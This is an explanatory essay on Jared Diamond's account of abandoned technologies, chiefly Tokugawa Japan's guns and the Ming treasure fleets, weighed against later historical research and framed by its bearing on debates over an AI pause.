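# Jared Diamond on abandoned technologies and what his argument implies for an AI pause

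## What Diamond argued about isolation, unity and abandoned technologies

Jared Diamond is an American scientist and writer whose 1997 book *Guns, Germs, and Steel* explains the unequal fortunes of the world's peoples by the geography of the continents they lived on. One of the book's smaller puzzles is technology abandonment, in which a society gives up a useful technology without replacing it with a better one. Diamond's best-known cases are Japan, which in his account almost entirely gave up guns after 1600, and Ming China, which stopped sending its large fleets across the Indian Ocean in 1433 and then lost the means to build them. Some European rulers also disliked guns, and several turned explorers away, but Europe as a whole gave up neither guns nor ocean voyages. Diamond explains the difference by isolation and political unity, and argues for each in a different part of the book.

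Diamond trained as a physiologist at Cambridge, then built a second career studying the birds of New Guinea and a third in history and geography, and won a Pulitzer Prize for the book (Lichtenberg 2026, *Genghis Khan got lucky with the weather. So did Mark Zuckerberg*). Now 88, he told Lichtenberg that half of anthropologists have been very helpful and the other half resent a "gallbladder physiologist" trespassing on their specialty.

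*Guns, Germs, and Steel* grew out of a question from Yali, a New Guinean politician, who asked Diamond in 1972 why white people had developed so much "cargo" (steel axes, matches, medicines, umbrellas) and New Guineans so little. Air University Press quotes the question in its review of the book. In *How to Organize a Rich and Successful Group*, the text of a 1999 talk, Diamond (2000) asked more broadly why history had taken such different courses on different continents over 13,000 years that Europeans ended up conquering Native Americans, Aboriginal Australians and sub-Saharan Africans, instead of the other way around.

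Diamond's discussion of abandoned technologies matters to the debate over an AI pause (a halt, for a set or open-ended time, to the development of AI systems beyond a stated level) because people in that debate often reason from precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews studies that look to the first years of the atomic bomb. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) takes from the historian Alex Roland the view that a military technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Diamond's cases help show when a society has given up such a technology without suffering for it.

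### Chapter 13: fads and neighbours

Chapter 13 of the book, "Necessity's Mother", is about where technology comes from. Diamond holds that most societies get most of their technology from other societies. This spread, called diffusion, can happen through trade, spying, migration or war. His examples include the silkworms that smugglers brought to the Middle East in 552 and the papermaking that the Islamic world learned after an Arab army beat a Chinese one at the Talas River in 751.

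Diamond says a useful invention spreads either because other societies see it and adopt it, or because societies that have it overwhelm those that don't adopt it. He cites New Zealand's Musket Wars as an example of both. Around 1818 one Maori tribe, the Ngapuhi, got muskets from European traders. Over the next fifteen years, tribes without muskets either acquired them or were conquered by tribes that had them, and by 1833 every surviving tribe had muskets.

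Two pages later, Diamond turns to lost technologies (the whole discussion is on pages 255 to 258 of the Norton paperback). He argues that technologies "must be not only acquired but also maintained", whereas people tend to assume that a useful technology stays until something better replaces it. Maintaining a technology, he adds, also depends on chance. Every society goes through what he calls fads, periods when people value useless things or reject useful ones. Rejecting a useful technology usually does it no lasting harm, because neighbouring societies keep using it and the society that dropped it can see what it is missing and readopt it. If it doesn't, its neighbours may conquer it.

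An isolated society lacks contact with neighbours who could reintroduce a technology or conquer those who lack it. Without either correction, its fads last, though nothing in the argument implies that isolated peoples are more prone to fads than anyone else.

Diamond's main example is Japan. Two Portuguese adventurers brought harquebuses, an early kind of long gun, to Japan in 1543. Japanese craftsmen copied and improved them, and by 1600, Diamond writes, the country owned more and better guns than any other. The samurai, Japan's warrior class, had reasons to dislike guns. Swords marked their rank, and their custom of standing in the open, making a ritual speech and fighting an opponent one to one became lethal once peasant soldiers had guns. Guns were also foreign, at a time when foreign things were falling out of favour. The samurai-controlled government confined gun-making to a few cities,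 then required a licence for each gun, then licensed only guns it had ordered itself, and finally cut its orders until Japan had almost no working guns. Diamond thinks Japan could safely give up guns because it was a populous island with no threatening neighbour. That safety ended in 1853, when Commodore Perry arrived with an American fleet full of cannon.

Historians of Japan now dispute how far the disarmament went, and Diamond's own accounts differ. In the book, he writes that Japan ended up with almost no guns. In a 1999 talk, he said the government cut the number it allowed to be made to a hundred a year, then ten, then three, until the country had none at all. He also said in the talk that when a prince in the middle of Europe banned firearms, either a neighboring prince invaded or the first prince saw his mistake and got guns again from across the border. He named no such prince in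 the talk, so he offers less evidence that rivalry between states reversed such bans in Europe than that Japan lacked this pressure.

New Zealand was at least as remote as Japan, but remoteness did not protect the Maori tribes from one another. A tribe that gave up muskets in 1825 would soon have faced a neighboring tribe that still had them. Japan had a single government after 1600, so it had no such rivals at home. Diamond's argument therefore depends on isolation from rivals, wherever they are, and Japan owed that isolation partly to the sea and partly to its single government. Chapter 13 compares Japan with the Maori but doesn't state that having a single government was also a condition.

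Diamond also gives several shorter examples. Aboriginal Tasmanians gave up bone tools and fishing. Torres Strait islanders abandoned canoes, as did the people of Gaua, in Melanesia, who later took them up again. Pottery disappeared throughout Polynesia, and the Polar Eskimos lost the kayak and the bow. An earlier version of the argument, a 1993 article in *Discover* magazine, included a case where people reversed such a loss. *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, a forum post that summarises the article, describes Pacific islanders who killed all their pigs, realised their mistake and bought new ones from other islands. Tasmanians, about 4,000 people in all, had no neighbours to buy from because rising seas had cut them off about 10,000 years ago. In the talk, Diamond dates the disappearance of their bone tools to about 3,000 years ago.

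These cases support the general point about isolation, but they differ from Japan's. As far as anyone knows, no Tasmanian authority banned bone needles. A population of 4,000 can lose a skill because too few people practise and teach it, and according to the forum summary, people may forget a technique unless they keep practising it and passing it on. Japan's government had millions of subjects and suppressed a weapon on purpose, so we can learn little from cases of forgetting about how long such a suppression will last.

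Diamond comments most directly on the present in a one-sentence aside in this passage. He writes that because almost all societies are now connected, we cannot imagine a fad going so far that a society would actually discard an important technology. This claim rests entirely on the mechanism just described. It concerns one society that turns against a technology while its neighbours keep using it, and Diamond does not consider neighbours who give something up together.

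### The epilogue: one court and many

Diamond tells the story of the Ming fleets, and makes his claim about political unity, in the epilogue, on pages 411 to 417. He said in 1999 that he had devoted seven pages to the subject at the end of the book. Readers often cite chapter 13 for the whole argument, but that chapter mentions the fleets in only one clause. The clause is part of a sentence that lists China's abandonment of ocean-going ships, mechanical clocks and water-driven spinning machines, along with Japan's abandonment of guns, as reversals in "isolated or semi-isolated" societies. The epilogue passage also appeared separately as a magazine essay, Prospect's *Disunity is strength*, without the argument about isolation.

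In the epilogue, Diamond tries to explain why Europe overtook China, which had led the world in technology through the Middle Ages with cast iron, the compass, gunpowder, paper and printing. His clue is the treasure fleets, seven state expeditions that sailed between 1405 and 1433, each with hundreds of ships up to 400 feet long and crews of up to 28,000. They reached the east coast of Africa decades before Columbus crossed the Atlantic. Then the eunuchs at the Chinese court, who had backed and captained the fleets, lost a power struggle. Their opponents stopped the voyages, eventually dismantled the shipyards and forbade ocean-going shipping. Historians have since contested several parts of this account, including how much of China's shipping the decision ended.

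Diamond insists that the quarrel was not peculiar to China, comparing it to the legislation that held back electric lighting in London in the 1880s and to American isolationism between the world wars. China differed in being politically unified, so one authority's decisions bound the whole region: "One decision stopped fleets over the whole of China." The temporary decision became irreversible because no shipyard remained in the country to build ships that would reveal the mistake, or to help rebuild other shipyards.

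Europe was politically fragmented into several independent, competing states, and Diamond uses Columbus's search for a sponsor to show the effect. Columbus, an Italian, served the duke of Anjou in France and then the king of Portugal, who refused him ships. The duke of Medina Sidonia and the count of Medinaceli also refused. The king and queen of Spain turned him down at first but agreed when he asked again, which Diamond counts as success on the fifth try. Diamond argues that if any one of the earlier rulers had governed all of Europe, the colonisation of the Americas might never have started. Six more European states joined in once Spain was visibly growing rich.

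Diamond's numbers are imprecise. In *How to Get Rich*, another text of the 1999 talk, he says that a new emperor stopped the Chinese fleets in 1432, whereas in the book a court faction stops them. He also says there that Columbus succeeded on his seventh try and that eleven countries rushed to colonize. The argument holds with any of these counts. A more awkward detail is that the duke and the count were Spanish noblemen, so Columbus approached fewer independent states than patrons.

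A small calculation shows how much work the number of courts can do. It is an illustration and not Diamond's own. Suppose that each of *n* courts backs a project with probability *q*, and that each decides independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one accepts is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Suppose any given court would back an unpromising project only one time in ten. The project has a 10% chance of going ahead with one court, 41% with five and 98.5% with forty. The same arithmetic applies to abandoning a technology. If each court that has the technology would keep it with probability 0.1, a single court gives it up 90% of the time, but forty courts all give it up only about 1.5% of the time.

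This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the courts decide independently. Courts that consult the same experts, or fear the same thing, will tend to refuse together. If all forty always reached the same verdict, the chance that at least one accepts would fall to 10%, the same as for a single court. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 54%. The formula also covers only the first acceptance, whereas in Diamond's account the other states must then see the success and copy it.

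### Why China had one court

Diamond attributes Europe's division and China's unity to geography. Europe's coastline is deeply indented, with five large peninsulas (Greece, Italy, Iberia, Denmark, and Norway with Sweden) that each developed their own languages and governments, and it has two islands, Britain and Ireland, big enough to stay politically separate. High mountains divide the interior. China's coast is smoother and its largest islands are smaller. The Yangtze and the Yellow River run west to east through rich valleys, and canals eventually linked them, joining two very productive core areas into one. Europe had many small cores, none able to dominate the rest for long. China first came under one ruler in 221 BC and has reunited after every later break-up. Europe still had about a thousand statelets in the fourteenth century and five hundred in 1500.

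The mountains are the weak point in Diamond's argument, since China is on the whole more rugged than Europe. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, an economics paper, tests the idea better with a model in which states form, compete and expand across a detailed map of Eurasia's terrain and farmland. In the model, either the terrain or the distribution of productive land is enough by itself to produce a China that keeps reuniting and a Europe that stays divided. This is good support for Diamond's account of how geography shaped states, but the model does not test his separate claim that a single state loses technologies that several states would have kept.

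This geographic explanation is in some tension with a story in which one court decision changes the course of a civilisation. Diamond's latest book is about when leaders matter, and in an August 2026 interview with Thought Economics he said that one leader cannot make a difference over entire continents and 10,000 years. The two accounts are consistent if geography determines how far a decision reaches. Any court may make a foolish choice, and in a unified region that choice binds everyone. In the same interview, he said the basic flaw of dictatorship is the lack of feedback, because a dictator who hears no criticism has no chance to correct course. In the epilogue, he makes much the same criticism of an empire without rival shipyards.

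Diamond grants that unity also helped China at first, because crops and inventions spread easily across a connected country. He concludes that technology may have developed fastest in moderately connected regions, where barriers were high enough to stop one ruler from taking everything but low enough to let ideas through. His examples are China for high connectedness, Europe for moderate and "possibly" India for low, so he has only three cases for this pattern, one of them uncertain. The calculation above doesn't produce a peak at moderate connectedness, because more courts always raise the odds. Any harm from too much division must come from something the calculation leaves out, such as inventions failing to cross borders.

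### Two mechanisms, and a name

Isolation keeps outsiders from undoing an abandonment, and political unity keeps anyone inside the region from ignoring it. Tasmania was isolated but was not a single state. Japan was both isolated and unified, so its abandonment of guns cannot show which condition was responsible. Ming China was unified but had plenty of foreign contact, which is presumably why Diamond uses the word "semi-isolated" in chapter 13.

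In his 1999 talk, Diamond presented isolation and unity as separate lessons from history, then combined them by calling China "a virtual gigantic island, like Tasmania". The comparison holds only if nobody outside China could have brought back the ships it abandoned or punished it for lacking them. A unified empire with a strong naval rival offshore would face the same problem as the European prince who banned guns, however firmly one court ruled it. An abandonment can therefore last only if whoever orders it has authority over every rival who matters, or is beyond those rivals' reach.

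In the talk, Diamond also named his claim that innovation does best at an intermediate degree of fragmentation, calling it the "optimal fragmentation principle." He was already applying it to companies, after economists and businesspeople had written to him about the book. One of his business examples complicates the principle, because German brewing was fragmented but did not benefit without competition. Germany had about a thousand breweries and the United States 67, yet the German industry was only 43% as productive, because local tastes and purity laws gave each German brewer a near-monopoly in its area.

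Diamond included the principle in the afterword he added to the book in 2003 (pages 430 to 434), along with objections that historians had sent him. The areas that can sensibly be called "Europe" and "China" changed over the centuries. China led in technology until at least the fifteenth century and may lead again, in which case Europe's advantage could be temporary and need no deep explanation. Competition between states can be destructive as well as creative, and he cites the two world wars as examples. The effect of fragmentation depends on how freely people and ideas cross the borders, and on whether the fragments differ from one another.

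He also concedes that the best degree of fragmentation depends on the goal. The degree that best promotes new technology may not be best for economic productivity, political stability or human well-being. In 1997 he had described abandonment almost entirely as error, either a fad against something useful or a folly that surviving shipyards would have exposed. The concession limits his principle to how fast a region innovates, and leaves open whether a particular technology is worth having.

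## Ming China's treasure fleets and the claim about political unity

Ming emperors stopped the treasure fleets' voyages three times and restarted them twice, and Chinese merchants kept sailing to foreign ports long after the last state fleet came home. Textbooks, however, have told the story much as Diamond does. Marcuse (2003), in the university lecture notes *Hist 2c, L 7*, quotes one that concludes, "The government's refusal was the end of the matter."

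### Three halts in fourteen years

*The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings* (Siu, 2023) reconstructs the events largely from the court's own chronicles. The Yongle emperor, who had seized the throne from his nephew, sent the fleets out from 1405 under Zheng He, a eunuch in his service. In the spring of 1421, lightning burned down three new halls of his palace in Beijing. He took the fire as a warning from Heaven and asked his officials for criticism. They complained that the voyages were draining the country, and he ordered a stop to them and to the building of new seagoing ships. He also jailed some of the critics, including Xia Yuanji, who had long managed the empire's finances. He relaunched the voyages early in 1424 and died six months later. His son, who owed the throne to the officials' support, cancelled the voyages in his first decree.

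The son died within a year. His successor, the Xuande emperor, revived the expeditions in 1430, just after Xia Yuanji's death, and a seventh fleet sailed early in 1431. Xuande died in 1435 and left the throne to an eight-year-old. The officials ruled in the boy's name, and this time they dismantled the navy. They abolished the post of commander of seagoing ships, dismissed its troops, moved marines to river transport, and ordered shipwrights to break up the seagoing vessels or rebuild them as boats unfit for deep water. Siu infers a general policy from an order that the chronicle records only for the coastal province of Zhejiang. A Macmillan textbook dates the breaking-up of the last ships with three or more masts to after 1474, so some large ships may have survived for forty years after the final voyage.

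The halt of 1424 lasted six years, and when it ended Xuande still had Zheng He and enough ships and crews for another expedition. Diamond's argument that the decision became irreversible once no shipyard remained can apply, at most, to the period after 1435. Some yards stayed open even then. In 1439 the young emperor ordered a seagoing ship for envoys from Bengal, and in 1447 shipwrights built one for envoys from Java. Mongol forces captured the emperor in 1449, which ended his attempts to revive overseas trade. When a later emperor, Chenghua (reigned 1465–1487), asked about new voyages, senior officials had the archives of the old ones destroyed, which suggests they thought a revival was possible.

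Siu attributes this persistence to changes in the court's finances. The palace and the ministries had shared a set of treasuries. Yongle let his eunuch commanders draw money and goods from them for the fleets, and eunuchs controlled the cargo that came back, so the ministries paid for the voyages and the palace collected the proceeds. When a child came to the throne, the officials audited the palace and took over its stocks of foreign goods. In 1436 they gave the emperor a separate fund, drawn from 15% of the empire's tax grain, and in 1442 the court set up a national treasury under the Ministry of Revenue. After that, an emperor who wanted a fleet had to pay for it from his own fund or ask for money from the officials who had abolished the last one. This probably did as much to prevent a revival as the loss of the ships.

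### The fleets, the ban and the ships

The maritime ban (*haijin*) was older than the fleets. The first Ming emperor introduced it in 1371, forbidding his subjects, on pain of death, to travel abroad without permission, build ocean-going ships or trade with foreigners. Diamond writes that the victorious court faction forbade ocean-going shipping after stopping the fleets, but by 1435 the prohibition was more than sixty years old.

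Ending the fleets seems to have loosened the ban. Siu argues that Yongle enforced it partly to protect the court's monopoly on foreign trade, so the court had less reason to enforce it once the court stopped trading. In 1431 Xuande refused a request from Zhejiang to let coastal people fish at sea. In 1437 the officials who had ended the voyages granted the same request from another coastal region, and fishing gave cover for private trade. Coastal shipping became legal in Fujian after 1452 and in Zhejiang after 1472. But the court tightened the ban whenever it feared disorder. It reissued the ban in 1449, the year a rebel leader with more than three hundred seagoing ships attacked the coast and besieged Guangzhou, and again in 1459 and 1460.

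Enforcement depended on local officials, many of whom profited from the trade. Local officials or military officers appear in most of the cases on Siu's list of people punished for smuggling between 1368 and 1529. In 1488 Ch'oe Pu, a Korean shipwrecked on the Chinese coast, described merchants who regularly sailed abroad and sold foreign goods openly. Chinese historians such as Lin Renchuan attribute the boom in private trade to the strictness of the ban, whereas Siu attributes it to the gap the state fleets left. On either account, the empire-wide ban failed to stop the trade.

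Zurndorfer (2016), in *Oceans of History, Seas of Change*, reviews the research that has replaced the older view that China withdrew from the sea. Restrictions were harshest in the sixteenth century, when the government banned two-masted ships in 1525 and even fishing boats in 1551. Smuggling and piracy grew with the restrictions, and several of the most powerful pirate leaders had been lawful merchants. In 1567 the court gave up and licensed private voyages everywhere except Japan. It issued sixteen permits a year for Manila, but Spanish records show that many more Chinese ships arrived. By one estimate, nearly 35 metric tons of silver entered China through Manila in 1597, probably more than twice the Ming government's tax revenue that year.

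Merchants could not have expanded so quickly if China had forgotten how to build seagoing ships, and there is more direct evidence that it had not. After 1435, the Ming government stopped giving ships to the Ryukyu Islands, a small kingdom between Taiwan and Japan, but let the islanders build their own in Fujian and hire Chinese sailors. Zurndorfer reports that the Japanese improved their ships around 1500 by copying Chinese designs. Two wrecks lie about 1,500 metres down off Hainan, an island in China's far south. According to Southeast Asian Archaeology, one carried Ming porcelain and was probably a private merchant ship from Fujian or Guangdong on its way to somewhere like Malacca.

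The range of Chinese voyages did shrink. The treasure fleets had reached East Africa, while later private traders went to Japan and Southeast Asia. A Chinese navigator's guide that reached Oxford in 1639 gives compass bearings as far as the mouth of the Persian Gulf. It probably draws on a work printed in 1537, so knowledge of the route survived, but the directions do not prove that anyone still sailed the whole way.

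China may also have lost the ability to build very large ships, but this depends on how large the treasure ships were. The official Ming history, completed in 1739, gives their dimensions as 447 feet long and 183 feet wide. *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans* (2014) accepts a length of over 400 feet, slightly more than Diamond's figure. Church (2017), in *Zheng He*, examines the suspicion that the Ming history's dimensions come from a novel of 1597. According to Witt (2015), in *Sanbao taijian Xiyang ji tongsu yanyi*, Church has also linked scholars' defence of these dimensions against contrary evidence to national pride. Estimates based on an 11-metre rudderpost from the Nanjing shipyard range from 150 feet to more than 500, depending on the kind of ship used for comparison. The yard itself is better evidence, because its surviving basins are at most 41 metres wide, too narrow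 for a ship 183 feet (about 56 metres) across.

Most of the lower estimates of the largest ships' length fall between 170 and 250 feet, which is still about twice the length of an ordinary trading ship of the time. A shipyard treatise of 1553 records that the plans had vanished, so China probably lost the design of these ships. It is less clear that the design was useful enough for its loss to count as technology abandonment. Merchants apparently did not go back to building such ships after 1567, when they could sail legally and earn a great deal of silver, perhaps because smaller ships suited them better.

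### Which explanations need unity

Historians give several reasons why the voyages finally stopped, and most would apply to a small kingdom as well as to an empire. The most common is cost. While paying for the fleets, Yongle was also building a new capital, digging the Grand Canal, fighting five campaigns against the Mongols and annexing Annam, in what is now northern Vietnam. Any government under that financial strain might cancel its most expensive ships.

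Siu disputes the separate claim that the voyages were unprofitable, calculating that the court resold pepper in China at a gross profit of 700 to 1,900%. That figure covers one cargo and leaves out the cost of the ships and some 27,000 men, so it doesn't show that the voyages made money overall. But the palace kept the pepper and passed the bills to the ministries, so it had a strong reason to continue.

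The threat on the northern frontier explains what happened after 1435 better than it explains 1435 itself. Yongle fought the Mongols and sent out fleets at the same time, so the threat alone did not force a choice. After the Mongols captured an emperor in 1449, officials had a much stronger argument against spending money at sea. This explanation is also hard to reconcile with the idea that China neglected its ships because it had no dangerous rival. The Mongols were a dangerous rival, but they fought on horseback, so China needed soldiers and walls to compete with them.

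The historian Timothy Brook, whose work Zurndorfer discusses, thinks the fleets had simply achieved their purpose, which was to bring foreign rulers into the tribute system. Under this system, envoys brought gifts to the emperor and traded on the side. Once it was working, it no longer needed such extravagant return missions. But the officials of 1435 also hurried foreign envoys home and limited how many could travel to the capital, so they seem to have wanted to scale back the tribute system itself as well as its cost.

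Political unity matters much only in the factional explanation. Courts everywhere have factions, but in a divided China the losing side's captains and shipwrights could have offered their services to another ruler, as Columbus did. Under a single court they had to wait for another emperor. That worked in 1430, when a new emperor reconsidered the project much as another king might have, so a single court can correct itself over time without a neighboring rival. After 1435, officials made such a reversal much harder by taking control of the money away from the emperor.

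### Geography, fragmentation and innovation

Diamond's wider theory is that geography kept Europe divided and China united, and that division protected innovation. In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Mark Koyama, Youhong Lin and Tuan-Hwee Sng used a simulation to test the claim about geography. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each about a day's walk from centre to corner, and gave each one values for ruggedness, heat, cold and the calories its land could yield. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BC, and the simulation runs for 500 steps of five years, to AD 1500.

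At each step, fertile hexagons are the likeliest to come into conflict with a neighbour. If state *i* fights state *j*, the chance that *i* wins and takes the contested hexagon is

*Y*ᵢ / [(*Y*ᵢ + *Y*ⱼ)(1 + *g*)],

where *Y* is the total productivity of a state's land and *g* measures how hard the terrain and climate make conquest. Two equal states on flat, temperate land each win half their wars. In very rugged country, where the economists set *g* at 2, each wins only a sixth, and two thirds of wars change nothing. Wars across the sea are rarer, and border hexagons sometimes break away from large states.

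The economists ran the simulation 30 times and measured unification by adding up the squares of each state's share of a region, which gives 1 for a single state and 0.2 for five equal ones. China passed 0.5 after about 300 steps and ended close to 1, while Europe was still at about 0.2. When the economists removed the physical obstacles, Europe also united, a few centuries after China. When they made farmland equally productive everywhere, the results barely changed. China lost its head start only when they removed both differences.

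The result addresses an objection from the economic historian Philip Hoffman, who had pointed out that more than 33% of China's traditional farming heartland lies above 1,000 metres, against about 6% of Europe. The location of the mountains matters more than their extent, because China's are mostly in the south and west and leave the northern plain open for one state to dominate, while Europe's separate several regions of similar strength. Hoffman could reply that the model leaves out his explanation, in which constant war between European rulers eliminated weak states and taught the survivors to fight better. The economists acknowledge this, but say that they can explain the pattern of states without Hoffman's explanation and that the two accounts may be complementary.

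Some historians support the second step of Diamond's argument, which the simulation does not test. Walter Scheidel argues that fragmentation prevented anyone from shutting innovation down across Europe, and that military competition drove institutional reform. Joel Mokyr argues that a divided Europe had a competitive market for ideas, which a centralised empire could more easily suppress. Scheidel could accept the evidence that private Chinese shipping survived and still point out that no other Chinese state existed to take over the ocean expeditions. But Hoffman's theory suggests that rivals preserve a technology when they use it in war, so a second Chinese state with its own Mongol frontier might have dropped the fleets too.

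Prosperity may also have helped to keep Europe divided, since Venice and the Dutch Republic were rich enough to defend themselves against much larger neighbours. The model omits this feedback. China's history would allow a better test, because by one count it was unified for only 1,142 of the 2,132 years between 221 BC and 1911. If Diamond is right, China should have lost more technologies in its unified periods than in its divided ones. The Mongol Yuan dynasty, which ruled all of China from 1279 to 1368, counts somewhat against him, since it permitted extensive overseas trade. Unity let a court impose a policy on the whole country, but that policy could as easily promote seafaring as restrict it.

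Any government can cancel its own fleet, so the Ming court did not need political unity to halt the expeditions. Unity did help the halt last, because it left the expeditions with only one possible sponsor, the emperor. Even so, the officials needed a child emperor, control of the treasury and a military disaster in the north to keep an emperor from reviving them. Unity gave the court much less power over private shipping, which involved thousands of people and many complicit officials. The fleets also depended on a unified empire's taxes. A divided China would have had more possible sponsors, but perhaps none that could afford to send 27,000 men across the Indian Ocean.

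## Firearms in Tokugawa Japan and the claim about isolation

Japanese villagers owned thousands of guns during the two centuries when Japan is commonly said to have had almost none. The common account comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), a book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) finds that most English-language writing on the subject relies on Perrin, although Japanese historians have argued against him since the 1980s. Japan did make fewer guns under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867, and the guns it made changed little. This did not amount to giving up guns, and Japan's distance from foreign enemies only partly explains why it made fewer and why they changed little.

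### Perrin's book and its readers

According to an essay in the Nippon Foundation's online library, Perrin learned while serving in the Korean War that a Japanese army equipped with guns had reached the Chinese border centuries earlier, and he wondered why the samurai he had heard about carried swords. The historian Watt summarised his answer in *A Giant Step Back* (1979), when Perrin's book came out. By 1575 a Japanese army could bring 10,000 gunners to a single battle, and some twenty years later Japan could land 40,000 in Korea. After 1603, as in Diamond's later account, the government suppressed gun-making, largely to satisfy samurai who resented peasant gunners.

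Perrin held that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637. Kirkus Reviews (1979) noted that, in his account, the authorities got rid of guns slowly and never formally outlawed them.

Some of his evidence was thin. In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the newsletter writer lupusyonderboy repeats the remark of an American naval officer who landed in 1855 on Tanegashima, the island where the Portuguese had first brought their guns. The officer wrote that the people "seemed scarcely to know the use of firearms", but a foreign visitor was in no position to know what they kept at home. The newsletter also gives the government's standing order to its gunsmiths in 1673 as 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next. On another reading, these numbers are totals for almost fifty years. Either way, they cover only what one gun-making centre produced,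 not the guns people already had.

Perrin meant the story to encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons. In a passage quoted in Rain's *Giving Up the Bomb*, he granted that it was "no exact analogy", but he called progress "something we can guide, and direct, and even stop." Elsewhere he offered Japan's experience as a model for the whole world. A class listed by MIT OpenCourseWare (2003) read Perrin and discussed what Japan's example could teach about avoiding destruction. Watt had doubted from the start that the example supported such lessons, because the episode took place in a closed feudal country during a long peace.

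### Who kept guns

In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was uniting Japan by force, ordered villagers to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. Later writers often treat this Sword Hunt as the beginning of Japan's disarmament. Enomoto, drawing on Japanese historians such as Fujiki Hisashi, argues that its main purpose was to mark warriors off from everyone else. The second article of the order mentioned only swords, and other orders let villagers keep guns to shoot animals that damaged crops. Local records that Enomoto collects show how many they kept:

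| Place | Year | Guns recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto, major parts of the domain | 1634 | 1,630 held by villagers |
| Kumamoto, major parts of the domain | 1641 | 2,173 held by villagers |
| Matsumoto | 1687 | over 1,000 held by villagers, 200 by warriors |
| Shiiba mountain, 955 households | 1745 | 436 held by villagers |
| Shiiba mountain | 1836 | 586 held by villagers |
| Mibu | 1863 | 158 held by villagers |

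The number of guns in Kumamoto rose by a third during the years when Perrin thought the Japanese were giving up guns. Shiiba had almost one gun for every two households, but it was a hunting district and doesn't represent the whole country. Counts like these also include guns that officials were about to confiscate. According to the historian Tsukamoto Manabu, officials in Matsumoto confiscated 500 of the 1,040 guns they found. One national estimate puts 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation during the period, but it is based on the size of the samurai population and may miss many guns that villagers held.

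Howell explains in *Making Sense of Senseless Violence in Early Meiji Japan* that villagers used guns mostly to frighten boar and deer away from their fields, and less often to kill game. He finds that the authorities seldom tried to restrict ownership, except under the shogun Tsunayoshi in the late seventeenth century and again in the 1850s and 1860s. When peasants brought guns to a protest, they generally fired them as signals.

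A villager's gun nominally belonged to the domain, the territory of his lord (*daimyo*). The domain kept a register of guns, and the village decided who could hold each one. Enomoto describes one village that refused to renew a man's permission because it thought him selfish, and gave the gun to someone it trusted more. Villagers sealed guns that nobody was using, and had to report repairs and replacements so that the domain could update its records.

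Rulers worried much more about how people used their guns. In 1610 the shogunate forbade villagers to fight over land or water with bows, spears or guns, and threatened to wipe out any village that did. Lords in turn generally did not fire on protesting peasants, partly because they feared losing their legitimacy. This understanding broke down in 1637, when thousands of peasants rebelled at Shimabara and Amakusa in the south-west. *Early Modern Japanese Firepower* (Keith 2008) describes a siege in which both sides used guns and cannon freely. One lord then confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory. The shogunate replaced him, and in 1639 the new lord gave the guns back. A government trying to disarm the country is unlikely to have allowed that so soon after a rebellion.

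Warriors kept guns as well. The shogunate required the lord of Mibu to store 80 for use in war. Lauro (2012), in *Displaying Authority*, shows that shoguns and lords carried guns in processions, weddings and funerals, and that marksmanship became one of the recognised martial arts. A Dutch trader who watched the governor of Nagasaki go hunting in the 1820s saw so many matchlocks with lit fuses that he wondered whether it was a military exercise. Lauro also takes up Howell's argument in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that guns had several "social lives" at once, since the same kind of weapon was a farm tool to a peasant and a sign of rank to a lord.

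### Fewer guns and old designs

Japan's gun-making did shrink, but not until decades after the last big battles between Japanese lords, in 1614 and 1615. Sakai, a gun-making city near Osaka, produced about 290 guns a year in the 1620s, a peak of 3,883 in 1653, and no more than about 500 a year by around 1700.

Historians disagree about why firearms then declined in Japan. Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman, both of whom lupusyonderboy quotes, think peace made guns irrelevant. Totman writes that they "went out of style because war ended." Alexander Astroth replies that the shogunate deliberately ended manufacture and innovation, and that its controls kept the lords from getting guns at home or abroad. From 1607, gunsmiths had to work in one town, Nagahama, and get government approval for every order. The shogunate also paid them whether or not they made anything, so they had less reason to look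 for other customers.

The timing of changes in gun production supports Astroth. Output rose after 1615, when it should have fallen if peace alone had ended demand, and the steepest drops followed new restrictions in the later seventeenth century. Some lords also wanted more guns than the shogunate would allow. According to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a guide from Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT), the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gun-making at Kunitomo, one of the main centres, and then set up a hidden gun works that ran for generations. Sendai also complicates Astroth's argument, because it shows that a wealthy lord could evade the controls.

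His claim about innovation is weaker. Kunitomo's gunsmiths kept making small improvements, such as lighter barrels and locks held together with screws. But Japan stayed with the matchlock, which fires with a burning cord, while European armies moved to the flintlock, which makes its own spark. The shogunate knew about flintlocks. In the seventeenth century Dutch traders offered the shogun flintlock pistols as a gift, and by Perrin's account he "was simply not interested." The shogun could have ordered copies, and he had no rival to stop him. He seems more likely to have seen no use for better guns than to have feared them.

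The evidence therefore supports the claim that gun production fell sharply and major technical change stopped for a long time, but not that Japan disarmed. The Japanese mostly stopped using guns in battle because the wars had ended. They kept using guns for other purposes and teaching people to shoot, so this is not technology abandonment by the definition used for the Ming fleets. Lupusyonderboy still finds the episode encouraging, and says he would be content if the world gave up nuclear weapons because they had come to seem irrelevant. Unlike Perrin's hope, this one depends on ending the conflict first.

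### Restrictions in Europe

Perrin knew that Europeans had also objected to guns, but held that their objections had no effect. Diamond similarly claims that neighbours forced European princes to rearm. The better-documented European restrictions applied to private gun ownership. *Book Review*, on Malcolm's *Guns and Violence*, describes how James II, a Catholic who became king of England in 1685, disarmed Protestants. In 1689, after his overthrow, English law recognised a right to keep arms, and later governments gradually tightened control again.

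James wanted to disarm his opponents but keep his own army's guns. Hideyoshi's order similarly applied to villagers but not to his warriors. A ruler can restrict private guns while buying more for the state, so rivalry with other countries need not undermine such restrictions. England tightened its restrictions over a long period, which suggests that rivalry did not undermine them there.

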